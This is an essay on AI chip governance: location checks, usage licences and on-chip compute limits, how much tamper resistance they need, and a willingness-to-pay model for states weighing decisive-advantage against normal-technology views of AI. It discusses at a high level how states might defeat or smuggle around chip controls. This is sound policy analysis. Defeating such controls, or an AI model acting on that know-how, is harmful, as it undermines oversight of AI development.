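# Decisive strategic advantage and what states would pay for AI compute

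## Why the security of AI chips depends on what an attacker thinks compute is worth

Companies build the most capable AI models on specialised chips, and since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the best of those chips to China and some other countries. Researchers and legislators have also proposed putting controls inside the chips, so that a chip would, for example, report its location or stop working without a valid licence. A state that wanted the computing capacity badly enough could try to defeat these controls. How much it would spend on trying depends on how much it thinks the capacity is worth, and two schools of thought disagree widely about that.

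Some people think the first state to build very powerful AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all rivals. The lead required is large and changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that being able to destroy everyone may be far from enough to rule them.

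The other school sees AI as a normal technology, a view the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform economies as electricity and the internet did, but over decades, because firms and institutions have to reorganise before they can benefit from a new technology. If this view is right, a short lead in building models would not necessarily give the leader power over anyone.

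### Training compute and why it is scarce

Compute is short for computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers repeatedly as the model works through examples. Training uses more compute than any other part of a model's development, but running the finished model takes compute too. Frontier training compute is the compute used to develop the most capable models of the day.

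Developers keep buying more compute because model performance has kept improving with it, along a fairly regular curve that researchers call a scaling law. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade. By the time the paper was written, a frontier developer typically used more than 100,000 top-grade chips.

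Supply has not kept up. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares compute with oil and steelmaking capacity, and the figures it collects make the comparison plausible. Nvidia had an estimated 80 to 95% of the market for AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The United States held roughly 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%. After inflation, a flagship Nvidia chip cost three times as much as its counterpart five years earlier.

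These facts also explain why governments that want to control AI try to control compute. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model, but chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold and an inspector can count, and a large cluster uses so much electricity that its owner will struggle to hide it. Smugglers still get around these controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two cutting-edge supercomputers. The true number is very uncertain because investigators see only the schemes they catch.

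### What a governed chip does

A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in mechanisms that report, limit or license its use. Much of the technology this requires is already in ordinary products. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives two examples. On-chip mechanisms block unauthorised applications on iPhones, and in Google's data centres they let the company check remotely that nobody has compromised its chips.

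Location checks are the mechanism closest to deployment on AI chips. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be, and using several servers can narrow down its position. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty mechanisms and rates the software version of this one as needing engineering effort but no fundamental research. Ansari reports an estimate that setting up and maintaining such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

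Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters of advanced chips to have some way of verifying where the chips are. Rehman (2026) complains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods. Either on-site inspections or timed signals would satisfy it. In November 2026 the bill was one of three chip-security measures that might go into the annual defence bill. The chip industry's trade association had called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's own staff had told him in technical discussions that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

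A usage licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computing on a chip. A meter on the chip counts the work done, and when the licensed amount is used up, the chip shuts down or slows drastically until its operator obtains another licence. Intel already sells server chips with features that customers pay to unlock in this way. A government could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that was no longer where it was supposed to be.

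Compute limits are more ambitious. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor that monitors everything going in and out. That processor could certify that a model took less than a given number of operations to train, without disclosing anything else about the model, or it could block training beyond the limit. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its keys, and it could also be set to disable itself permanently.

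Nobody sells a chip like that yet. Ansari lists on-chip metering and hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take eighteen months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips in service had them. Some specialists doubt that the approach can be made safe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that without a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips already in use, on-chip mechanisms will probably have design flaws that can't be fixed later.

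Chip security has mostly meant protecting a chip's user from outsiders. The deeper difficulty here, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, is that the user is the suspect, and has physical possession of the chip and as much time as the work requires. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these features are not typically designed for a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The whole scheme therefore depends on tamper resistance, which is how difficult it is to disable the mechanisms with the chip in hand, and the scheme's designers need to know how much tamper resistance is enough.

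### The commercial security rule

The standard view in commerce is that protection is good enough if breaking it would cost more than the attacker would gain. A safe that takes $50,000 of labour and equipment to open is good enough for $10,000 in cash, but not for $1 million.

Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked the rule out for computer systems. By cost to break they mean the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw. What surprises people is the other side of the comparison, because a thief who finds a flaw in a widely sold product can use it on every customer. For a thief who robs one victim after another, all of them equally rich, they value the flaw at

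E = (s × L − c × F) / d

where s is the chance that a theft succeeds, L the loot, c the chance of conviction, F the cost of the punishment, and d the chance that each use exposes the flaw and leads to a repair. Suppose that a theft brings in $60,000 on average, net of expected punishment, and that each one carries a one-in-ten risk of exposing the flaw. The flaw is then worth $600,000. A customer with $60,000 at stake who buys $100,000 worth of protection has bought too little, since the thief is looking at the whole market. Doubling the chance of exposure would halve the flaw's value.

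If one flaw would unlock every AI chip of a given design, an attacker can weigh the cost of breaking that design against the value of all the chips they could unlock. The defender is in a much better position if the attacker has to break each chip separately.

Either way, the rule requires an estimate of what the attacker would gain, measured by the attacker's own values. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) describes a case in which a defender ranks cities by air departures and protects Chicago first. The attacker ranks the cities differently, so the defence achieves nothing until the defender has protected a second city as well. A chip designer who measures security against the market price of compute makes the same kind of mistake if the attacker cares about something other than the market.

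Schechter and Smith assumed that thieves want money and won't mount an attack they expect to lose money on. They treated terrorists and business competitors separately, because both can gain from the damage itself. A state in an arms race resembles the competitor, because it wants extra compute partly to improve its position relative to a rival, and market prices don't reflect the value of that position. O'Gara and colleagues likewise warn that evading the controls undetected could bring "significant economic or military advantages".

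The value an attacker places on compute is only an upper limit on what it would be rational to spend on an attack. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who chooses how much effort to put into attacking systems of varying weakness. This attacker never makes more than about 37% of the effort that the potential gain would justify, because past some point further effort adds too little to the chance of success. If the system is strong enough, the attacker does not try. The exact percentage is specific to that model, but the general point holds for any attacker who weighs costs. A cheaper substitute, such as smuggled chips without the mechanisms, lowers the attack budget further.

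Designers have begun to specify how much an attacker might spend. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), for example, takes a clandestine $1 billion project as its main threat. An estimate of a state's budget has to start from what the state believes about AI.

### A formula for willingness to pay

Willingness to pay is the most an actor would give up to obtain something. For a state considering a given quantity of extra compute, a simple expression separates the beliefs that matter:

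W = q × Δp × V + (1 − q) × M

W is the state's willingness to pay. q is the probability the state assigns to the AI race having one winner, meaning someone who gains a decisive strategic advantage. Δp ("delta p") is how much the extra compute would raise the state's own chance of being that winner. V is the value the state places on winning, including what it would give to avoid living under a rival who had won. M is the compute's ordinary economic value, from research, commercial services and other productive uses.

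The first term of the sum applies if believers in decisive advantage are right, and the second if Narayanan and Kapoor are. A state that is sure of the normal technology view has a q of zero, so its W equals M. M may differ from the world market price, since a country under export controls cannot buy freely at that price and may value chips above it. As q rises, W depends more on the stakes of the race. A race narrative, meaning a public account of AI as a contest between states that one of them will win, affects W mainly by raising q and V.

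It does much less to Δp, so a large V does not determine W. Take 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, roughly the price of Nvidia's H100 in its first years, and let M be the resulting $3 billion. Suppose two states each value winning at $100 trillion, about a year of the whole world's output. The first thinks there is a 50% chance that the race has one winner and that the chips would raise its own chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points. Its W is $51.5 billion. The second puts the chance of a single winner at 5% and the gain from the chips at 0.01 percentage points. Its W is $3.35 billion, only slightly more than the price of the chips. These figures are invented. The first W is about fifteen times the second entirely because the states' estimates of q and Δp differ.

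Δp is the most questionable of the four terms. It is the difference between a state's chances with the compute and without it, and it can be close to zero for a state that is too far behind to catch up or safely ahead. It also shrinks if the rival responds by buying more compute. In formal models of races, it depends on how much compute each side has and how decisive a lead is.

The expression weights outcomes only by their probability, with no extra allowance for fear. It also omits the ordinary earnings from compute if someone wins, which would be small compared with V.

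### Three senses of "unbounded"

People who take the AI race seriously sometimes say that winning it has unbounded value, or that a state would pay anything to win. This can mean three different things, and a chip designer would respond differently to each.

An infinite willingness to pay can mean that the state would pay any finite sum if it could. Since neither q nor Δp can exceed 1, W is infinite only if V is, so the government would have to regard defeat as a loss that nothing could offset. The commercial rule then has no solution, because no cost to break is high enough. The assumption is also rather extreme, since it implies that a single chip would be worth an infinite sum if it changed the odds at all.

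A weaker claim is that the state's budget is the only limit. W is finite but larger than anything the treasury can raise, so what the state can spend depends on its budget and not on W. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to compare the cost of circumvention, which they called the work factor, with the attacker's resources. Their example was a four-letter password, which allows 456,976 combinations. It may be adequate against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second would try them all in under half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder added that nobody can calculate the work factor for many mechanisms, because the attacker is waiting for someone to make a mistake. The fallback they described for such cases is to make sure that a break-in leaves a trace. Ansari recommends much the same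 standard for chips held by states.

Or "unbounded" may be used loosely to mean far above the market price. The first of the two states above has a W of $51.5 billion for chips that sell for $3 billion. A designer who based the cost to break on the market price would set it about seventeen times too low. The commercial rule still works in this case, and the designer needs only a better estimate of W.

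## The case that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the rest

People who expect a decisive strategic advantage set q, the chance that the AI race has one winner, well above zero. Their reasons concern superintelligence, which means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most of them expect it to follow soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine and collect statements by its proponents. The argument has four premises:

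1. AI systems will take over most of the work of AI research, and progress in AI will then speed up greatly.
2. At that speed, a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability.
3. A gap that large gives the leader weapons or cyber capabilities that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
4. The leader can then keep its lead, if necessary by forcing everyone else to stop.

Amadori and colleagues point out that this argument also assumes the state that builds superintelligence can control it. Many people doubt that, and some of them conclude that racing defeats its own purpose.

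What a state would pay for chips depends on which of the premises it believes. Some raise Δp, the difference that extra compute makes to the state's chance of winning. Others raise only q or V, the value of winning.

### From Bostrom to *Superintelligence Strategy*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its standard form. In his account, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the system supplies most of that effort, each improvement can speed up the next. Whether one project ends up alone in the lead depends on how long this takeoff lasts compared with how far apart in time the projects are. If it lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before the runner-up has started, but if it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time.

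The book discusses compute mainly as an overhang. If software is the last thing missing, the world may already have enough hardware to run many copies of the first human-level system, or to run it very fast. In that case, a software breakthrough decides who is first, and the stock of chips affects how far the winner advances in the following weeks.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made compute central to the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. The chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* assumes that the largest training clusters will keep growing about threefold a year. He expected the largest in 2026 to equal a million of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost tens of billions of dollars, and the largest in 2030 to equal a hundred million H100s, cost more than $1 trillion and use over 20% of American electricity production. Public data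 up to June 2025 mostly matched the forecasts in the series. He thought a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI, but that having the most compute would still matter afterwards.

Aschenbrenner also argued that the AI build-out is affordable by comparing it with past government efforts. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each peaked at about 0.4% of American GDP, or roughly $100 billion a year at today's scale. In the Second World War the United States borrowed over 60% of its GDP, equivalent to more than $17 trillion today. These figures also give a rough idea of how much a government can raise when it thinks its survival is at stake.

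In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept much of the argument but don't want anyone to act on it. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.) They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries in most matters but leave their nuclear deterrents working, from a "strategic monopoly", which would let it overcome the deterrents as well. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to a monopoly, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

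*Superintelligence Strategy* cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests. It proposes that states treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with a licence for each sale, and with location checks and off-switches on the chips themselves. The main purpose is to keep chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors. This sets a rather modest standard for chip security, since a terrorist group can't spend what a superpower can. A superpower that believed superintelligence would give the first state to build it a strategic monopoly would have much more reason to defeat the same security measures.

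### Does AI speed up AI research?

The most detailed numbers for the first premise are in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of the *Situational Awareness* series. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, or half an order of magnitude, which comes to a factor of 100,000 over a decade. He expected that AI companies would soon be able to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, whereas a leading laboratory had a few hundred. He estimated that a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times faster, so that a decade's progress would take a year. Hendrycks and colleagues use very similar figures, with 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a person producing a tenfold speedup overall.

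A vast increase in research effort would produce a fairly small increase in speed, mainly because compute is limited. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important bottleneck. Another bottleneck is the work AI cannot yet do. If AI did 70% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 30% at their usual pace, research would go only 3.3 times faster. A tenfold speedup would require AI to do 90%. He accepts that the last part of the job may be particularly hard to automate, and guesses that this would cause a delay of a couple of years.

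He replies that automated researchers would waste less compute. They could test more ideas at small scale, as human researchers did with the first transformer (the design behind today's language models), which was trained on eight chips in a few days. They would also make fewer mistakes. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly concludes that there is a good chance compute will not slow the process until its late stages.

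Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute rather little to progress at the frontier, which is awkward for this side. Aschenbrenner credits the point to a friend, James Bradbury, and calls it perhaps the most compelling form of the objection. A plausible explanation is that academics don't have the laboratories' chips.

By October 2026 there was more evidence that AI was doing a good deal of the work in AI development than that it was making the research ten times faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages of the feedback loop are arguably visible already, because coding agents now have a crucial role in AI engineering. Their role doesn't show how much faster the research is going, and a tenfold speedup remains a forecast. The paper also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778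 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

The bottleneck objection implies that an intelligence explosion is less likely, which lowers q. But if experiments limit research, an extra chip also contributes something that no amount of automated effort can replace, which raises Δp. If Forethought is right, a state with better software could win with fewer chips, but it would still want many to run its automated researchers. The first premise therefore raises the value of compute whichever side is right, as long as AI can do most of the research.

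### What a lead of a few months would be worth

For the second premise, the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* relies on a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead, and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. This is roughly consistent with his other estimates. He expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years would amount to at least 20 or 30 years of technology.

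A lead of a few months would not be decisive through better weapons alone. If progress were ten times faster than usual, three months would bring two and a half years of ordinary progress, and armies often fight on roughly equal terms with equipment further apart than that. Aschenbrenner nevertheless calls it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if the intelligence explosion is rapid. The leader might not need to build new weapons, because the first superintelligent systems could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking them. At his rate of five orders of magnitude a year, a three-month lead would give the leader about 18 times as much effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, that is a quarter of the jump he describes between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-4. It would be a real advantage, but nobody knows whether it would be enough to disable another country's armed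 forces.

Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, doubts that the gap would ever be so clear-cut. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that superintelligence will come in many small steps and at different times in different fields. One side might lead in cyber operations and the other in materials science, so neither would have a comprehensive advantage. He adds that discoveries need validation and new products need factories, a point that proponents of the normal technology view take much further.

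Spies could also close the gap. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think espionage would make any lead short-lived, and Aschenbrenner partly agrees. He expected American laboratories to develop an advantage in algorithms that might be equivalent to having a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. He also expected China to steal it unless the laboratories greatly improved their security.

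If that happened, the two countries would differ mainly in compute, and chips would become more valuable to the thief because it would already have the other ingredients. A state that stole a finished model would avoid the cost of training it but would still need chips to run it. Poor security at American laboratories could therefore increase what a rival would spend on breaking governed chips, even as it reduced the rival's need to train its own models.

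The second premise raises Δp most for states that are close together, where a month gained might change which of them is ahead.

### Nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed state deters attack because it can still destroy the attacker's cities after being hit. To dominate such a state, the leading state would have to take away that ability or make it irrelevant. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find missile submarines and mobile launchers, that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Hendrycks and colleagues describe similar possibilities.

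RAND's version is more guarded. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyber defences that it allowed "a splendid first cyber strike". The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike leaves the enemy unable to retaliate. A wonder weapon was one of five problems he said might arise, along with a broader shift in the balance of power, help for non-experts who want to make dangerous weapons, AI systems that act as independent agents, and instability caused by the race itself.

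James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks the wonder weapon and the shift in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that nuclear weapons broke the link between a country's size and its ability to defend itself. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, massive economic growth from AGI in one state would not by itself leave a nuclear-armed rival open to invasion.

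To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find and disable almost every weapon on the first attempt. Nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions, and the defender would have many cheap countermeasures, such as disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, adding decoys, randomizing its movements, or delivering weapons by means other than missiles. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he thinks if every physically possible capability counts as a threat, sensible policy becomes impossible, and racing to acquire such powers would make little sense either.

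A proponent can answer that superintelligence matters because people can't list in advance what it would invent. Aschenbrenner allows for entirely new kinds of weapon. That answer is fair against any particular countermeasure, but it is very hard to test. Fearon's case is strongest against the claim that the leading state could disarm or invade a nuclear power. It is weaker against subnuclear dominance, since a state could keep its missiles and still lose its markets, its allies and the security of its computer networks. He thinks a nuclear state would still have ways to resist coercion over vital interests. If he is right, winning is still worth something, but V is much smaller than Aschenbrenner supposes.

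The third premise raises V but not Δp, so it is not a reason for a state with no chance of winning to pay more for chips.

Fearon's countermeasures also limit what a fearful state should pay for chips. If $50 billion of extra submarines, decoys and secure communications would restore its deterrent, it would be foolish to spend $200 billion on compute for the same purpose. Fearon warns, however, that this sort of arms race would itself be costly and dangerous.

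In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare similarly, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to work whatever course AGI takes, and does not try to win the race or slow it down. Their proposal does not settle whether the dominance argument is correct. If the strategy succeeded, a country could come second without disaster, and coming first would be worth less.

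The follower could also sabotage the leader instead of buying chips. Under MAIM, it would try to spoil the leader's training runs, first through spies and hackers and, in the extreme case, by attacking data centres. If that were easy, much of the leader's extra compute would be wasted, and the follower would need less of its own. Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious moment to start.

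None of this helps a chip designer much if the attacker's leaders disagree with Fearon. Karl Mueller, one of the two Rideout authors, argues in a chapter of the same collection as Fearon's that leaders' beliefs about AI will shape their behaviour whether or not those beliefs are correct. Role-playing exercises provide a little evidence of this. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on a series in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought it gave a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though this meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The participants were not spending real money, so the exercises are weak evidence of how much they would have spent.

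### Keeping the lead

A leader could keep its lead by force. Amadori and colleagues describe the most direct version, in which the winner threatens or attacks all other AI programmes until they stop. That requires the third premise to be true already. The lead could also grow by itself. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which the AI company Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

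Leads in cyber operations may not last. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, calls the first mover's advantage there "significant but perishable". A flaw in an enemy's software is useful only until somebody repairs it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, considers how Washington or Beijing might lose power and influence as AGI develops, as well as gain it.

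Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, works out when an economic lead would last. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their hardware. For the hardware gap, the equation is

rate of change of Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λ × Δh

Δh is the leader's lead in hardware and Δy is its lead in income per person, both on a logarithmic scale. μ measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. λ measures the gap's own tendency to widen, or to close if λ is negative. ψ is a constant drift.

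A simplified case shows how the loop works. It assumes that hardware is the only limit on how much AI each bloc can use, that the blocs are otherwise equal, and that ψ is zero. If capital earns a third of all income, the income lead is two thirds of the hardware lead. With μ at 0.15 a year, reinvestment widens the hardware gap by 10% a year. The gap closes if the follower's efforts to catch up narrow it by 15% a year, but keeps growing if they narrow it by only 5%. The percentages are invented, and the full model has several more loops, but a small change in one rate can determine whether a lead is temporary or permanent.

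Sytsma ran the full model thousands of times with widely varying assumptions. In some runs the follower caught up, and in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, sometimes with a hundredfold gap in income. An intelligence explosion could cause this, but so could reinvestment alone. Sytsma assumes that AI works reliably and can replace human labour completely. The results therefore show that lasting dominance is possible under generous assumptions, but not how likely it is in the real world.

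Believing that a lead will last mainly raises V, because a permanent victory is worth more than a temporary one. In Sytsma's model, it also affects when compute is worth having. A follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by making a bigger effort later, and it can usually do little once an intelligence explosion is under way. A follower that believed this would pay most for compute early on. Chip controls that held for three years could then be useful even if someone broke them in the fourth.

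### A threshold or a gap

Proponents describe the race in two ways, often in the same essay. In one, the first state to cross a threshold wins. In the other, the outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is. Aschenbrenner writes about reaching superintelligence first, but he also says that a lead of two years rather than two months "could easily make all the difference", because a country two years ahead would have time to pause for safety work. Mazarr rejects the idea of a single threshold, as does a 2026 commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. Sytsma judges dominance by whether the lead is growing.

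Even the original argument is better described in terms of the gap between projects, since Bostrom's conclusion depends on how that gap compares with the length of the takeoff. The gap also makes a large difference to the state in second place.

If there is a threshold, a state that is 12 months behind and has no hope of overtaking the leader will not cross it first, whatever it does. Extra compute doesn't change that state's chance of crossing first (Δp is zero), so it is worth only what it earns in the ordinary economy.

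Now suppose the leader can dominate only if its lead is large enough, and the follower doesn't know how large that is. It thinks any figure from 0 to 24 months is equally likely. If it is 12 months behind, it puts the chance that the leader can dominate it at 50%. Compute that narrows the gap by one month reduces this to 11 in 24, or about 46%. If the follower would pay $10 trillion to escape domination, that month is worth about $417 billion to it, even though it still has no chance of winning.

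The formula for willingness to pay has no place for this benefit, because Δp counts only a state's own chance of winning. A gap adds a third term:

W = q × Δp × V + (1 − q) × M + Δb × D

Δb is how much the extra compute lowers the rival's chance of dominating without raising the state's own chance, and D is what the state would pay to avoid being dominated. In the example, Δb is about 4 percentage points and D is $10 trillion.

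The new term can also be zero. A follower 30 months behind, with the same beliefs, would expect the leader to dominate it anyway, and closing one month of the gap would not change that. The extra compute would help only if it closed more than six months. If the follower were unsure whether even a 30-month lead was enough for the leader to dominate it, each month closed would again have some value, though probably less. D is also limited if the state can protect itself more cheaply in another way, such as by improving its nuclear forces.

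If dominance depends on the size of the lead, the leader also has to keep buying chips to stay far enough ahead, and it has reason to buy more to regain each month of lead it loses. If dominance depended only on crossing a threshold first, a leader sure to do so would gain no strategic advantage from more chips.

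## The case that AI is a normal economic technology

If AI is a normal technology, q is close to zero and compute is worth only M, its ordinary economic value. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they deny that a more capable model quickly makes its owner more powerful.

### From invention to adoption

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides progress in AI into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which often happens only after firms have reorganised and legislators have changed the law. Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster invention does not necessarily speed up the rest.

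The main example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners who simply electrified their plants gained little. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised people.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis prediction tool made by the company Epic shows why people are cautious. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in the tests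 partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

Some learning also has to happen in the real world. The program AlphaZero taught itself in a few hours to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice and correction, but the process took over two decades because developers had to make the cars safe at each step before letting them practise in harder conditions.

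In a September 2025 guide to their position, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model on the day it comes out, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. The original essay cites a similar finding from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Both figures are now old, but the distinction still matters when someone cites the number of users as evidence of economic change.

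### Why a lead might not last, or matter much

In *AGI is not a milestone*, from May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of decisive strategic advantage. They argue that hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly for private companies, and that nobody can keep secrets at that scale. They thought Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones. In their view, the speed with which the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up surprised analysts who were thinking of AI as something like a nuclear weapon.

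People who see AI as a normal technology think that how well a country uses it matters more than where it was invented. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the debate, traces this idea to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that a general-purpose technology makes a country powerful by raising productivity across its whole economy, which takes decades. The country that spreads it most widely can therefore gain more than the one that invented it. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany was ahead in chemistry, but the United States rose because it had a broader base of mechanical engineers, who introduced machine tools in one industry after another.

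By this standard, the American advantage in 2025 came mainly from digitised firms, cloud computing and a trained workforce. China was well behind on all three, though its government has since made adoption a priority.

As a rough calculation, suppose AI adds half a percentage point to a country's growth every year for 30 years, leaving its economy 16% larger than it would otherwise be. A six-month lead over a rival in this process would make the country about 0.25% richer at any given time. That is too little to let it dominate the world, but in a $20 trillion economy it is worth $50 billion a year. Extra chips would provide that lead only if a chip shortage were holding adoption back, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles are elsewhere.

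They draw the same conclusion about export controls. They say supporters of the controls admit that the controls won't widen the American lead by more than a few months, which matters little if diffusion takes decades. A government that agreed would have less reason to build controls into chips, and its rival would have less reason to break them.

Followers also limit what the leader can charge. When anyone can download a model that is nearly as good, the price of the original tends to fall towards the cost of running it. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026), a blog post, compared the open Chinese model Qwen 3.5-35B with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two scored about the same on selected benchmarks, but a million input tokens (fragments of words) cost $0.10 for Qwen and $3.00 for Claude. This is weak evidence about the frontier, since Anthropic already had stronger models, but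 it suggests that a developer has limited time to earn back the cost of training before a cheaper equivalent appears.

Cheap models reduce the commercial return on frontier training. They do not necessarily make chips less valuable, because people may use models more when they are cheap, and running them takes compute.

Narayanan has since qualified the argument about price. In *Up the Stack* (July 2026), he and Akash Kapur say AI companies will probably avoid selling a cheap commodity by moving into applications that customers find hard to leave. (Kapur is a fellow at New America and no relation to Sayash Kapoor.) In a passage that the investment firm Marcellus reprinted, they note that business software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades. If they are right, coming first could be very profitable, but the profit would still be an ordinary commercial one, which a state could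 include in M.

### What a chip earns

The owner of a chip can rent it out or use it, and rent is easier to measure. If a chip lasts T years, its value today is

m = the sum, for each year t from 1 to T, of (p × 8,760 × u − c) / (1 + r)^t

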